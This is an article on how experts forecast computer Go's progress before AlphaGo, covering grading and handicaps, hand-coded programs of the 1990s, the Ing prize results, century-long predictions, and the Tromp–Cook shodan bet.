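# Expert forecasts of computer Go before AlphaGo

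## How Go strength is measured and what the forecasts were about

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that play the board game Go. From the 1990s until 2015, Go programmers, professional players, computer scientists and journalists predicted when a machine would beat the best humans. Some expected it in the mid-2010s, and others thought it might take a century. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who had already written in 1965 that Go would be even harder to program than chess because its principles are "more qualitative and mysterious".

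Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 points. Stones don't move after they are placed. A player who occupies every empty point next to an opposing stone, or next to a connected group of them, captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points can never be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Black moves first, and White usually gets a few points added to the final score to compensate. The game ends when both players pass. Strong players do this long before the board is full, as soon as they agree on who controls each area. Beginners often start on a smaller board of 9 by 9 lines.

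### Grades and handicap stones

Amateur grades start at about 30 kyu, for someone who has just learned the rules, and count down to 1 kyu. Next comes 1 dan, or shodan, the grade of a strong club player, and the dan grades then count up to 7. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, writes these grades as 1p to 9p. Although both scales use the word "dan", a professional 1 dan is several grades stronger than an amateur 1 dan.

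When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and puts handicap stones on the board before play starts. One stone roughly offsets one amateur grade, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the time. A game without handicap stones is called an even game. Handicaps were very useful for tracking programs that had no chance against a professional in an even game, because the number of stones a program needed to win showed roughly how much weaker it was.

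The other common measure is a rating calculated from many games. Most published ratings of programs came from KGS, an online Go server where programs played against anyone. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, equates one amateur dan on KGS with a gap of roughly 230 Elo points. That gap gives the stronger side a 79% chance of winning an even game.

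### Converting a result into a grade

Nick Wedd, who collected the results of public games between people and programs, needed to put amateurs, professionals and handicaps on a single line. The rules he used appear in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which charts the leading programs from 1989 to 2017:

- One amateur grade equals one handicap stone.
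- One professional grade equals a third of a stone.
- Professional 1 dan equals amateur 6⅓ dan, which makes professional 9 dan equal to amateur 9 dan.
- A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones.

The half stone is subtracted because White moves right after the handicap stones are placed, and having the next move is worth about half a stone. Wedd also assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level of play.

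Suppose a program receives four handicap stones and beats a professional 9 dan. The professional counts as amateur 9 dan and the handicap is worth 3½ stones, so the program plays at about 5.5 dan (9 − 3½ = 5½). That level is very strong for an amateur but nearly a full grade below the weakest professional.

One game is weak evidence, and Wedd's charts allow a margin of one stone either way. With that margin, the win in the example makes it somewhat unlikely that the program is below 4.5 dan, but sets no upper limit on its strength. A loss with the same handicap would make it somewhat unlikely that the program is above 6.5 dan. The half stone is well within this margin, and Wedd does not always include it. When a 6 dan gave 11 stones, for instance, he plotted the game at 6 kyu instead of 5½ kyu.

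Computer-go.info lists other weaknesses in the data. The programs ran on very different hardware. An event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, while AlphaGo's match of October 2015 used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The "leading programs" in the games may have been a grade or so weaker than the best program of their day. The humans' grades come from many national associations and Go servers whose standards differ considerably, though Wedd treats nearly all of them alike. The British Go Association describes the KGS scale as slightly weaker than the European one, close to the American, and rather stronger than the Japanese. So the strength meant by a forecast of "a shodan program" is uncertain by a grade or so, in addition to any uncertainty about the date.

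The ratings for the early years are even worse. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) reports a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, that programs seldom entered human tournaments before they played on KGS, so they had no proper ratings.

Human opponents could also learn a program's habits, which could distort the results by far more than a grade or two. Wedd warns on computer-go.info that someone who keeps playing the same program can improve against it by nine stones or more. His example is HandTalk, a leading program of the 1990s. In 1995 it received a 13-stone handicap against three trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan, who had each played it only once before, and beat two of them. By the conversion rules, that is a performance of about 7½ kyu. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, then an amateur 5 kyu, gave HandTalk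 20 stones and won, which would put it near 25 kyu, some 17 grades lower. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but he had also spent many games looking for its weaknesses, and Wedd thinks this practice mattered more. The problem eased from 2008, when the leading programs had all adopted methods with a large random element and no longer repeated the same mistakes predictably.

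### Why the chess method failed

In 1997 the IBM machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who had said in 1988 that no computer would do so before 2000. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes the recipe behind such programs. The program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, until it has a tree as large as the computer can handle. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. The programmers refine the search so that it drops branches where one side is obviously playing badly, and run the program on the fastest hardware they can get. The same recipe worked for checkers and Othello.

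The formula that scores the tips is the evaluation function. It assigns a number to a position without playing it out. The usual method of look-ahead is alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose a program has established that move A leaves it slightly ahead whatever the opponent does. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it examines wins a piece for the opponent. The program can skip the remaining replies to B, because the opponent would choose that reply or a stronger one, so B is already worse than A.

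Skipping lines helps a great deal, but the tree still grows exponentially. With w possible moves at each turn, looking d moves ahead produces w^d positions. Plaat gives the best case for alpha-beta as the square root of that number, so a program that always tries the best move first can look twice as far ahead for the same effort.

Go has more legal moves per turn than chess, and its games last longer. Silver and colleagues put chess at about 35 legal moves per turn over 80 turns, and Go at about 250 over 150. (Schaeffer and his co-authors say roughly 40 legal moves for chess and more than 250 for Go.) That gives about 35^80, or 10^123, possible sequences of play in chess and 250^150, or 10^360, in Go. No computer could search either number of sequences, so it is more useful to compare how far ahead a program can search. *Research Re* (2024), a study of game-tree search, contains a calculation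 for chess. At a million evaluations a second and the tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours, a program that examines every line gets 5 or 6 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. With 250 legal moves per turn instead of 35, the same machine gets between 3 and 4 moves deep in Go. Perfect pruning would double both depths, but 7 moves is very little when a stone can affect play a hundred moves later.

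Shogi, or Japanese chess, falls between chess and Go. *Neural Networks for Chess (2022)* estimates that it has about 80 possible moves per turn and reports that alpha-beta search works "just barely" for it.

*Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001), a survey by two researchers who had written Go programs themselves, makes a good argument that Go's difficulty was not only the width of its game tree, which faster computers would have dealt with in time. By the standard estimates, Go on the 9 by 9 board has about 10^40 positions, against 10^50 for chess, and its game tree is smaller too. Yet in 2001, four years after Deep Blue's win, programs were still weak at 9 by 9 Go by human standards. Bouzy and Cazenave consider and reject the explanation that nobody had put as much effort into it as IBM had put into chess. They blame the evaluation function, which they call the biggest obstacle in computer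 Go.

Later events favour their diagnosis that evaluation was the main difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues report that by 2014 the top programs were on a par with the best humans on the small board. By then, programmers had stopped trying to write an evaluation function and instead estimated who was winning from large numbers of fast, mostly random continuations to the end of the game. Hardware had also improved, so this evidence is not conclusive.

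Go positions are hard to score. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces and adjusting for where they stand gives a useful rough score, and the side with an extra queen nearly always wins. In Go, all stones are alike and a single stone is worth very little. The score depends on which groups of stones will live and which will die, and that can depend on fights that have not started yet.

Bouzy and Cazenave describe the obvious formula for evaluating a position, which gives Black a point for every black stone and every empty point with only black neighbours, does the same for White, and subtracts. This is fast, and it is correct once the board is completely filled in. But human players stop after about 250 moves on the full board, when ownership is still a matter of judgement. In their experiments, a program playing against itself needed about 720 moves to reach positions that the formula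 could score, which is deeper than any search goes. The programmer therefore has to write rules for judging which stones are connected, which groups have room to live and which are already lost. Some of these rules need small searches of their own. The resulting function is unreliable, and it is also too slow for alpha-beta search, which has to call it millions of times.

A chess program on a faster machine looks further ahead and plays better, so forecasters could predict some of the progress in chess by extrapolating the speed of computers. In Go, however, increases in processor power did little for the strength of programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info.

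### Three events that people forecast

A prediction about "computers mastering Go" could refer to at least three different things, and the dates make little sense until one knows which.

The most modest target was a program of shodan strength, able to hold its own against a strong club player. Another was a program that could win an even game on the full board against a professional of any rank. The most ambitious was to beat the best player in the world. On Wedd's scale a shodan stands at 1, the weakest professional at 6⅓ and a 9 dan professional at 9. So more than five stones separate a shodan from the weakest professional, and fewer than three separate the weakest professional from a 9 dan. The second gap is somewhat wider in practice, because 9 dan is the highest grade and the best players are stronger than an ordinary 9 dan. Even so, a forecaster who expected a program to beat a professional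 soon but the champion only decades later would have needed some reason to think the last few stones were unusually hard to gain.

Board size matters too. In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, a professional 9 dan, in an even game, but they played on a 9 by 9 board, so the win fit none of the three descriptions.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in even games in October 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

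Later accounts differ on which event the old forecasts were about. Silver and colleagues write that people had believed a win over a human professional in an even game was at least a decade away. Plaat recalls that experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away, and that beating the world's strongest players would take longer.

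## Hand-coded programs and forecasts of up to a century, 1990 to 2006

Since nobody could write a fast, reliable evaluation function for Go, programmers in the 1990s tried to encode what good players know. Their programs contained hundreds of rules and thousands of stored moves, and examined very few positions before each move. *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) describes one such program in detail. Fotland wrote about 30,000 lines of code for the part that chose moves, working alone and part-time over ten years.

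### How the programs chose a move

Many Faces first analysed the position from the bottom up, working out which stones were connected, which groups had room to live, and how much influence each side had over the open areas. It classed the game as opening, middle game or endgame, and rated the score on a scale from "way ahead" to "way behind".

About 200 rules then proposed moves. Some rules depended on the score, so the program tried unsound invasions when it was far behind and played extra moves to secure big captures when it was far ahead. Other proposals came from several hundred patterns, each covering 8 by 8 points, and from a library of joseki, the standard move sequences in the corners. The library held over 36,000 moves in 1993, and Fotland reported 44,000 when he entered the program in a tournament in 1997.

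Many proposals came with a few follow-up moves. The program played these through internally, added moves to settle any group still in danger, and scored the result. It gave every point on the board a value between +1 and −1, depending on which side controlled it and how firmly. As part of the scoring, it ran small searches to find out whether particular stones could escape capture. All this was so slow that Many Faces examined fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move, while a chess program on a PC examined 100,000.

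Michael Reiss, the English programmer who wrote Go4++ (later Go++), relied less on rules. Reiss and Burmeister, who described the program for the same 1997 tournament, wrote that Reiss was only 2 kyu, weak for a leading Go programmer, and preferred simple calculations on large amounts of data. Go4++ used about 15 general patterns to pick about 50 candidate moves. It tried each one, estimated the resulting territory, and played the move with the best estimate. It therefore looked only one move ahead on the whole board, although it also ran local searches. This approach helped Go4++ cope well with other programs' odd moves, which someone writing rules was unlikely to foresee.

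The most successful program of the mid-1990s was Handtalk, by Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor in Guangzhou. Few details of how it worked were public, but Peterson (1997) wrote in *Silicon Champions of the Game* that it appeared to combine some pattern matching with a limited search. He was reporting on an event in Providence that brought together leading programs for seven games. Handtalk was the farthest of these programs from championship level.

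Adding knowledge by hand was slow, so Fotland tried to automate it. He had Many Faces replay professional games and save the surrounding pattern whenever the professional chose a move the program had not considered. This was much less useful than he expected. Many of the moves belonged to fights too large for an 8 by 8 pattern, and others depended on reading far ahead, so the local arrangement of stones did not explain them. The parts of a program also depended on one another. By 2001 Fotland counted more than 50 major components that a strong program needed, and a bad enough fault in any of them could lose the game.

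### The Ing prize

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan ran an annual tournament for programs from the mid-1980s, and the winner could earn more money by playing people. Its opponents were usually three young players of about amateur 6 dan, many of them inseis (trainee professionals). Prizes started at NT$100,000, roughly US$4,000, for winning two games out of three with 17 handicap stones. A program that won this could then try for the next prize, at 15 stones, and the prizes rose to NT$1 million at five stones and NT$10 million at two. The top prize was NT$40 million for winning a best-of-seven match without a handicap. Estimates of its value in US dollars range from just over $1 million to $1.6 million, partly because the Taiwanese dollar fell during the decade.

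Accounts differ on who the opponents for the top prize would have been. Computer-go.info describes it as a prize for beating the trainees in even games, while Smart Games, Fotland's website, gives the condition as beating a top professional. The difference is about three grades on Wedd's scale. No program ever got near enough for anyone to need to settle it, as the results on computer-go.info make plain:

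| Year | Program | Handicap stones | Program's result | Prize won (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | 17 | lost 0–1 | – |
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | won 3–0 | 100,000 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | lost 0–3 | – |
| 1993 | Handtalk | 15 | lost 1–2 | – |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | lost 0–3 | – |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 15 | won 2–1 | 150,000 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 13 | won 2–1 | 200,000 |
| 1996 | Handtalk | 11 | lost 0–3 | – |
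| 1997 | Handtalk | 11 | won 2–1 | 250,000 |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | 9 | lost 0–3 | – |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | lost 0–3 | – |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | lost 0–3 | – |

(The foundation counted a handicap of 11 stones as "ten moves", so some accounts give every handicap as one lower.)

These results come from a small number of games played under poorly controlled conditions. In 1995 Handtalk's opponents at a 15-stone handicap were nine or ten years old. According to computer-go.info, a reporter stepped on the main power cord around move 100 and shut down all the computers. The players restarted all three games from the beginning.

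Still, the table shows that the handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones in 1991 to 11 in 1997, or one stone a year. At that rate, programs would have been playing the trainees in even games around 2008. The organisers were a little more cautious. In *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998), a page for the press on computer-go.info, they saw "little prospect" of a program strong enough for the top prize "for at least ten years". Progress then stopped, with three different programs losing all nine games at nine stones. The offer of the top prize expired in 2000, and the foundation's sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament. Programs had won NT$700,000 of the roughly NT$81 million on the scale, all of it at handicaps of 11 stones or more.

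By Wedd's conversion rules, Handtalk's 1997 win is a performance of about 5½ kyu. Other games of the period suggest very different strengths for the same generation of programs. In 1998 Goemate, Chen's successor to Handtalk, won an even game against Saori Ishihara, a ten-year-old with a Japanese grade of 1 dan. Chen gave the win little weight because he thought she was weak at judging which groups would live and had improved unusually slowly for a child.

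In August of the same year Martin Müller, an amateur 6 dan and the author of the program Explorer, gave Many Faces 29 stones and beat it by six points. By Wedd's rules, that result puts Many Faces at about 23 kyu, though the rules are unlikely to be reliable for so large a handicap. The game appears in Müller's *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (2001), where he judges most of the computer's moves "quite reasonable". Many Faces lost because it fought a stronger opponent on even terms when it could have played slow, safe moves and kept most of its lead. It first wasted moves on a doomed group in one corner. Later Müller killed a second group, whose two areas looked safe but depended on each other. Many Faces won the Ing Cup three months after the game.

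The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* gave a sensible middle estimate, putting Go4++ at about 8 kyu in 2000. That is 13 grades below the weakest professional and 16 below a 9 dan.

### A year and a half per move

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times published George Johnson's *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, which explained why Go was different from chess. Nearly everyone Johnson interviewed thought the methods of computer chess were useless for Go. Fotland was the bluntest: "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go." He said a program had to play "smart like a person". By then his program, Many Faces, had about 1,100 patterns and considered only 5 or 10 of the roughly 200 moves available on a typical turn.

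Hans Berliner, an expert on computer chess at Carnegie Mellon University, said that losing a single pawn may decide a game between world-class chess players 99% of the time, whereas a Go player can lose a whole fight at the edge of the board and still win elsewhere. David Mechner, a top-ranked amateur player who was studying computer Go, said it was hard to express fuzzy ideas in code, such as stones that might or might not end up connected.

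Johnson estimated how much computation it would take to search 14 moves ahead in Go, with seven moves by each side. A player has about 200 moves to choose from, so the search has more than 200^14 endpoints. Pruning brings this down to about 10^16 positions. Deep Blue analysed about 200 million chess positions a second. At that rate, the search would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or a little over a year and a half, for one move.

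The division is correct, but the answer depends heavily on what goes into it:

- The pruning is perfect. 10^16 is close to 200^7, the square root of 200^14. A real program would need longer.
- Scoring a Go position takes no longer than scoring a chess position. On Fotland's figures for 1993, it took something like 1,000 times as long.
- The program examines every legal move. Many Faces ignored at least 95% of them.
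- The search has to be 14 moves deep. With the same pruning, seven moves would take seconds.

The newspaper later corrected Johnson's definition of a "ply", which is a single move by one player, not a move and its reply. The error does not affect his estimate, which he calculated for 14 individual moves.

Johnson's estimate is also for a 1997 machine, and it does not imply a century. The year and a half in his estimate is about 280,000 times the three minutes a chess player has per move at tournament pace. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they would make up that factor in 27 years, by 2024. If they take two years to double, the date would be 2033. Allowing for an evaluation function 1,000 times slower adds another 15 to 20 years, which gives a range of about 2039 to 2053. Johnson did not make this extrapolation, and he had a reason not to, since he argued that even after finishing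 such a search, a computer would have no significant advantage over a person because it could not tell which of the final positions was good.

### Piet Hut's hundred years

The article's best-remembered forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go enthusiast. Hut told Johnson that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and possibly longer. The article includes no calculation to support this. It is unclear whether Hut meant the defeat of a human champion, which is the event Johnson discusses.

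Hut argued in support that a reasonably intelligent person who took up Go could beat every existing program within a few months. This was an exaggeration, at least for someone who had not practised against the program in question. Ishihara was already 5 kyu in 1995 or 1996, and she still lost to Goemate in 1998. The gap between programs and champions was enormous whether or not Hut was right, but forecasting when it would close also required an estimate of how fast it was shrinking. The Ing results up to 1997 were the best public evidence of that speed, and they suggested the gap would close in a decade or two.

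Johnson gave another reason to expect a long wait. He wrote that a computer would need the kind of intuitive knowledge that is "the hallmark of human intelligence" to play even a decent game, and that the defeat of a champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. On that view, a forecast about Go becomes a forecast about human-level intelligence in general, and a century was not an outlandish guess for that in 1997. The premise was weak, however, because many people had once thought that chess needed human-like judgement too, and Deep Blue had just shown otherwise.

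In a 2016 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Johnson called Hut's view "the prevailing wisdom" of the time. Many people certainly expected computers to take a long time to master Go, but there is less evidence that specialists expected it to take as long as a century. The Ing organisers spoke of at least ten years, and the programmers who answered Darren Cook's survey in 1997 were estimating when a program would reach 1 dan, a much more modest goal.

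### Levy's 2035 and the surveys of 2001

David Levy had a better record than most forecasters. A former Scottish chess champion who founded the Computer Olympiad, he bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. He later correctly predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning world chess champion in 1997. Levy described his forecasts for Go in *The Games Computers Play*, which he wrote for HuffPost UK in early 2016. He had predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. After that, he often said that programs would reach world-champion level around 2035.

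The first of these was correct but not difficult. In November 1994 Go Intellect, the best program in that year's Ing tournament, lost all three games to youth players even with a 15-stone start. The second rests on Levy's own recollection. His reasons were the number of possible moves and the fact that strong players could not explain their judgements. Experts would say that one side had "better shape", but could not define shape or say how much it was worth. Levy asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not get this knowledge out of the experts.

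This is a good argument against programs like Many Faces, and Fotland's trouble with patterns from professional games supports it. But it assumes that a program can only get knowledge from a programmer who understands that knowledge. Peterson's 1997 report describes an exception in backgammon, where Gerald Tesauro of IBM had built a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Backgammon programs of this kind ranked among the top 20 players in the world. Researchers had reason to doubt that the method would succeed in Go, because it had generally worked less well in Go and other games without dice. The dice seem to have helped by forcing the network into a wide variety of positions as it learned.

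Fotland had spent two decades writing rules by hand, but in a 2002 interview, quoted by fireproof in *15 years ago* on a Go forum, he said that in the long run the only way to write a strong program was to have it learn from its own mistakes. He added that "no one knows how to do that yet" and did not predict a date.

Academic surveys were pessimistic but imprecise. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded in 2001 that the standard methods of artificial intelligence were very useful to Go programs but could not produce a strong one, and that Go would require new methods. In the same year, other researchers cited Müller's view that a program of world-championship strength was still many decades of work away. Taken literally, "many decades" from 2001 means the 2030s at the earliest, which is if anything more pessimistic than Levy's forecast. Müller had written a Go program and knew the others well, so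 his view is harder to dismiss than Hut's.

### Why faster processors hardly helped

The best programs were at about 8 kyu around 2000 and had barely improved six years later. In August 2006 the Taipei Times put the best program at about 9 kyu. Charles Matthews, a 3 dan player in Cambridge, thought the top programs might have improved from 8 kyu to 7 kyu, but even this seemed generous to him, because a 3 dan should have had a hard time giving a 7 kyu program nine stones and he did not.

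Processors were doubling in speed every two years, so they became about eight times faster over this six-year period. For a program that searches every move, looking one move further ahead in Go multiplies the work by about 200, or by 14 if the pruning is perfect, so the faster hardware would not have been enough for that. In chess, where the factor with perfect pruning is about 6, an eightfold speedup was enough to look one move further ahead.

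The actual programs did not search every move. Many Faces could have used a faster processor to consider more candidates, but Fotland deliberately kept the number small, because each extra candidate was another chance for an error in the evaluation function to make the program play a terrible move. Go4++ already scored 50 moves and played the best of them. It would have gained little from scoring the next 50, which its patterns had ranked lower.

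The best evidence that the programmers did not lack computing time is that they left much of it unused. Before the 1998 Ing Cup, the developers of nine programs told the organisers whether their programs did any computing during the opponent's turn. A program limited by speed would use all of this extra time, but eight of the nine used none of it and the ninth used only a little. Chen thought that using it would be easy to arrange but might not be important. Arnoud van der Loeff, who wrote TurboGo, replied that time was certainly not a problem for his program.

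### Whether a century followed

One forecaster, Bob Myers, derived a date about a century away. Myers, who ran a website called Intelligent Go, told the Taipei Times in 2006 that an evaluation function for Go was at best 100 times slower than one for chess, and that Go had four times as many branches at each move. He estimated that these differences made a chess-like approach 10^27 times more demanding than computer chess. (The newspaper misprinted the figure as "1,027".) With computing power doubling every 18 months, a computer might play Go this way sometime in the 22nd century.

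The last step is right, since a factor of 10^27 is about 90 doublings, or 135 years, which leads to roughly 2141. But the factor itself is questionable because it implies a search more than 40 moves deep with no pruning. Myers did not say how deep the search had to be, but a fourfold difference per move grows to 10^25 only after 41 or 42 moves, and the slower evaluation supplies the remaining factor of 100. For 14 moves, the depth in Johnson's example, the factor falls to about 3 × 10^10 and the date becomes 2058. If pruning is also perfect in both games, the factor falls to about 1.6 million and the date becomes 2037.

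One could defend the greater depth by noting, as Fotland did, that people read further ahead in Go than in chess, and that even a beginner can follow a ladder, a forced chase across the board, for 60 moves. But people do this by looking at one line and ignoring nearly all the others. If a program could do the same, its search would not grow fourfold with every move, so the calculation would not apply to it.

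Myers limited his date to "these techniques". With that condition his conclusion is reasonable, and so is much of what the pessimists of the 1990s believed. Hand-written knowledge was improving slowly, and faster hardware could not make up for that. But this did not mean that a computer would need a century to win. If faster processors don't make programs stronger, the date depends on when somebody finds a method that works, which Moore's law can't predict. It could have taken five years or a hundred. The failure of the existing methods was a reason to be very unsure of the date, but many people took it as a reason to expect a late one.

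There were signs in 2006 that other methods might do better. At Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, Thore Graepel, David Stern and their colleagues had built a program that chose its moves from a database of about 180,000 professional games. Graepel rated it at about 10 kyu, roughly a grade below the best programs, and it took about ten milliseconds a move. Even he suspected that Go required human faculties that computers still lacked, such as visual recognition and spatial reasoning. In September, a month after the article appeared, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the search method UCT. Programs based on it did get stronger on faster machines.

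## The 1997 survey of programmers, a bet and a prediction market

Darren Cook, an English programmer living in Japan, entered a computer Go event in Tokyo in September 1997, two months after The New York Times printed Hut's estimate of a hundred years. He asked the other participants, who also wrote Go programs, when a program would first play at shodan level. This was a much easier goal than the one Hut had in mind. Nick Wedd reports in the British Go Association's *British Go Journal* (2011) that their answers ranged from 1999 to 2500, with a median of 2010, much earlier than Hut's estimate.

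According to computer-go.info, Cook asked "others" besides programmers, so the sample may have been wider than the entrants in Tokyo. A 2012 blog post, *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, says he also asked when programs would beat world champions, but it gives no dates. None of the three accounts gives the individual answers or the number of replies, so we can't score the champion question or tell whether most answers were close to 2010 or scattered over decades. One advantage of the median is that the person who said 2500 affects it no more than someone who said 2011.

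The accounts also differ on how strong programs were in 1997. Wedd's article puts the best at about 10 kyu, while computer-go.info's page on the bet gives "around 1-kyu". The second figure must be a mistake, since Handtalk's 11-stone win that year was a performance of only about 5½ kyu.

A median of 2010 was fairly cautious for the time. The handicap in the Ing matches had been falling by one stone a year. At that pace, a program starting at 5½ kyu in 1997 would reach shodan around 2003, and one starting at 10 kyu would get there in 2007. So the typical respondent expected progress to slow.

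The forecasts may still have been optimistic, because many of the respondents, including Cook, were trying to write such a program themselves. On his entry form for the tournament where Reiss and Burmeister presented Go4++, Cook wrote that he had spent four years on his program, the last few months full-time, and that he wanted it to reach shodan or better.

### The bet and its terms

John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist who played at 1 kyu, was one of the people who replied. He wondered whether people would still be so optimistic if they had to stake $1,000 on their estimates, and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted. The bet resembled the one David Levy had made about chess in 1968, although Levy risked much more. He wrote in HuffPost UK that his £500 was over half a year's salary.

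Tromp had made the bet about beating one player, who could improve, rather than about the strength of programs in general. Wedd thinks a Dutch 1 kyu was a reasonable substitute for a shodan in 1997, because Dutch 1 kyus were stronger than 1 kyus elsewhere. By 2010, though, Tromp was a strong European 2 dan. Both men had understood that he would improve, so this did not breach the terms, but Cook's side now needed a program stronger than shodan.

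They renegotiated nearly everything else. They cut the match from ten games to seven and held it in London in the last days of December 2010, alongside the London Open tournament. Tromp rejected a plan for fast games of 40 minutes a side, and they agreed on an hour and fifty minutes each with no overtime. Tromp played on a real board with a physical clock, so Cook had to relay every move between the board and the computer while the program's time ran. Wedd had estimated that this could use up 20 minutes in a game. After two games they gave the program an extra 15 minutes.

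In 1997 Tromp and Cook had agreed that Cook could use any hardware he could bring to the playing site. Thirteen years later this was too vague, because programs had begun to use a search method that got much stronger with more computing power, and one of them, MoGo, had played on 800 cores of a supercomputer. Cook took the rule to mean what "a serious computer nerd might have at home", which allowed two networked machines but not a cluster of 20. Tromp agreed, with a limit of $5,000 on the equipment's value. They later decided that the computer had to be in the room for the first two games, but that Cook could connect to a remote one for the other five if it was not a supercomputer.

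Cook was free to use any program he could get. The obvious candidate was Zen, rated 4 dan on KGS, but its author and publisher were not enthusiastic about the match. He used a development version of Many Faces of Go instead, which by then was rated 2 dan on KGS.

### The 2010 match

Go players expected Tromp to win. A poll in the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), by shapenaji, Magicwand, freegame and others, drew 36 votes before the match. Tromp got 22 votes (61%) and the computer got seven. Two voters thought the match was too close to call, and five chose a joke option in which Kasparov switches games to defend humanity. Of the 29 people who picked a winner, 76% chose Tromp.

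The main argument in his favor was that programs' ratings were too high. John Fairbairn, a regular on the forum, said that people did not take games against programs seriously and had not yet studied the programs' weaknesses. He also suspected that programs won many games through precise play in the endgame, where he thought amateur dan players lost 10 to 20 points.

Another user, a European 1 dan, tried it. He beat a program rated 1 dan on KGS by more than 160 points in an even game, then by more than 50 while giving it three stones. He narrowly lost the next two handicap games, then easily won another even game. A real 1 dan could hardly lose so heavily with three stones, but the games involved only one program, and its opponent was tired and had set out to test it.

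Tromp won the match 4–0. As Wedd describes the games:

- In the first, Many Faces lost a large group on the left edge and carried on as if the group were alive, until Cook resigned on its behalf.
- In the second, it killed one of Tromp's groups and took the lead, wasted a move through what looked like a bug, and later lost a group of its own.
- From the third game Cook rented a machine from Amazon for $2.48 an hour, with twice the power of the notebook he had been using. He did not yet have the key for the 64-bit version of the program, so it kept running out of memory and moving too early.
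- The fourth was the only game on the faster machine with everything set up properly. Tromp had killed a group by move 43 and stayed ahead.

According to the British Go Association's *London Open 2010*, Tromp thought the score did not reflect how close the games had been. He said he would not repeat the bet, because he expected to lose within a couple of years if programs kept improving at the same rate.

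Tromp's 4–0 win over Many Faces is very weak evidence that the optimists of 1997 were wrong about shodan, because he should have beaten a shodan program. The conversion table that Wedd cites, which he warns is not very reliable, makes KGS 1 dan equal to European 1 kyu, so a KGS 2 dan program would be a European 1 dan. Tromp's last European rating was 2231 and an average 1 dan is rated 2100, so he was a little over one grade ahead. If one grade gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning each game, as on KGS, he had a 96% chance of being first to four wins and a 39% chance of doing it without losing a game. The result is about what one would expect if Many Faces fully deserved its rating.

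The ratings are better evidence on Cook's original question. Wedd counts at least four programs with dan ratings on KGS before the end of 2010, and concludes that a computer "probably reached shodan level in 2009, and certainly in 2010". Sources disagree on whether Zen was 1, 2 or 3 dan in 2009, but all put it at shodan (1 dan) or above. Fairbairn's doubts about inflated ratings could justify a date about a year later.

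### The 2012 rematch

Tromp played again in January 2012, this time against Yoji Ojima's program Zen and with no money at stake. According to the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012), the match was a best of five on KGS, with Tromp connecting from his home in New York and Zen from Japan. Zen was now rated 4 to 5 dan. It ran on a computer with two six-core processors, which Ojima apparently thought would make it half a stone to a stone weaker than the version that had earned the rating.

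Opinion on the forum had changed a lot in a year. In *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*, the user hyperpape (2012) added a poll in which 24 of 39 voters backed Zen, and 13 of them picked the exact score of 3–1. The poll shows no closing date, so some voters may have seen a game or two first.

Tromp won the first game after Zen had thrown away a large lead. He then lost three in a row, resigning the third after only 65 moves, even though he could learn the program's habits during the match and it learned nothing about his. Posters in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* suggested that he was tired, since he was playing at eight in the evening on consecutive days and the last game fell on a Monday. A British 4 dan thought that Tromp had started copying Zen's cuts in the centre of the board, which Zen handled better, but saw no need for excuses because Zen was strong. Commenters on the 2012 blog post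 put Zen at about European 3 dan in slow games, a grade above Tromp, which fits its 3–1 win well.

Tromp had bet that computers would not overtake him before 2011. At even stakes, the bet showed only that he thought this more likely than not. One poster congratulated him on having predicted "to the year" when it would happen, which is too generous, since he would also have won if it had taken until 2050. He made a real forecast after the 2010 match, and it was a good one, since he lost a little over a year later.

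### Sixty per cent by 2020

In August 1997, players in an online prediction market gave a computer about a 60% chance of becoming the Go champion before 2020. The programmer Hal Finney (1997) pointed to this market on 20 August in *Re: Computers and games*, a reply to someone on a mailing list. A computer had just beaten the world Othello champion six games in a row, and the person had asked how long it would take one to beat the best Go players. The market, the Foresight Exchange, was a game based on Robin Hanson's proposal for markets in ideas, in which players traded claims about the future.

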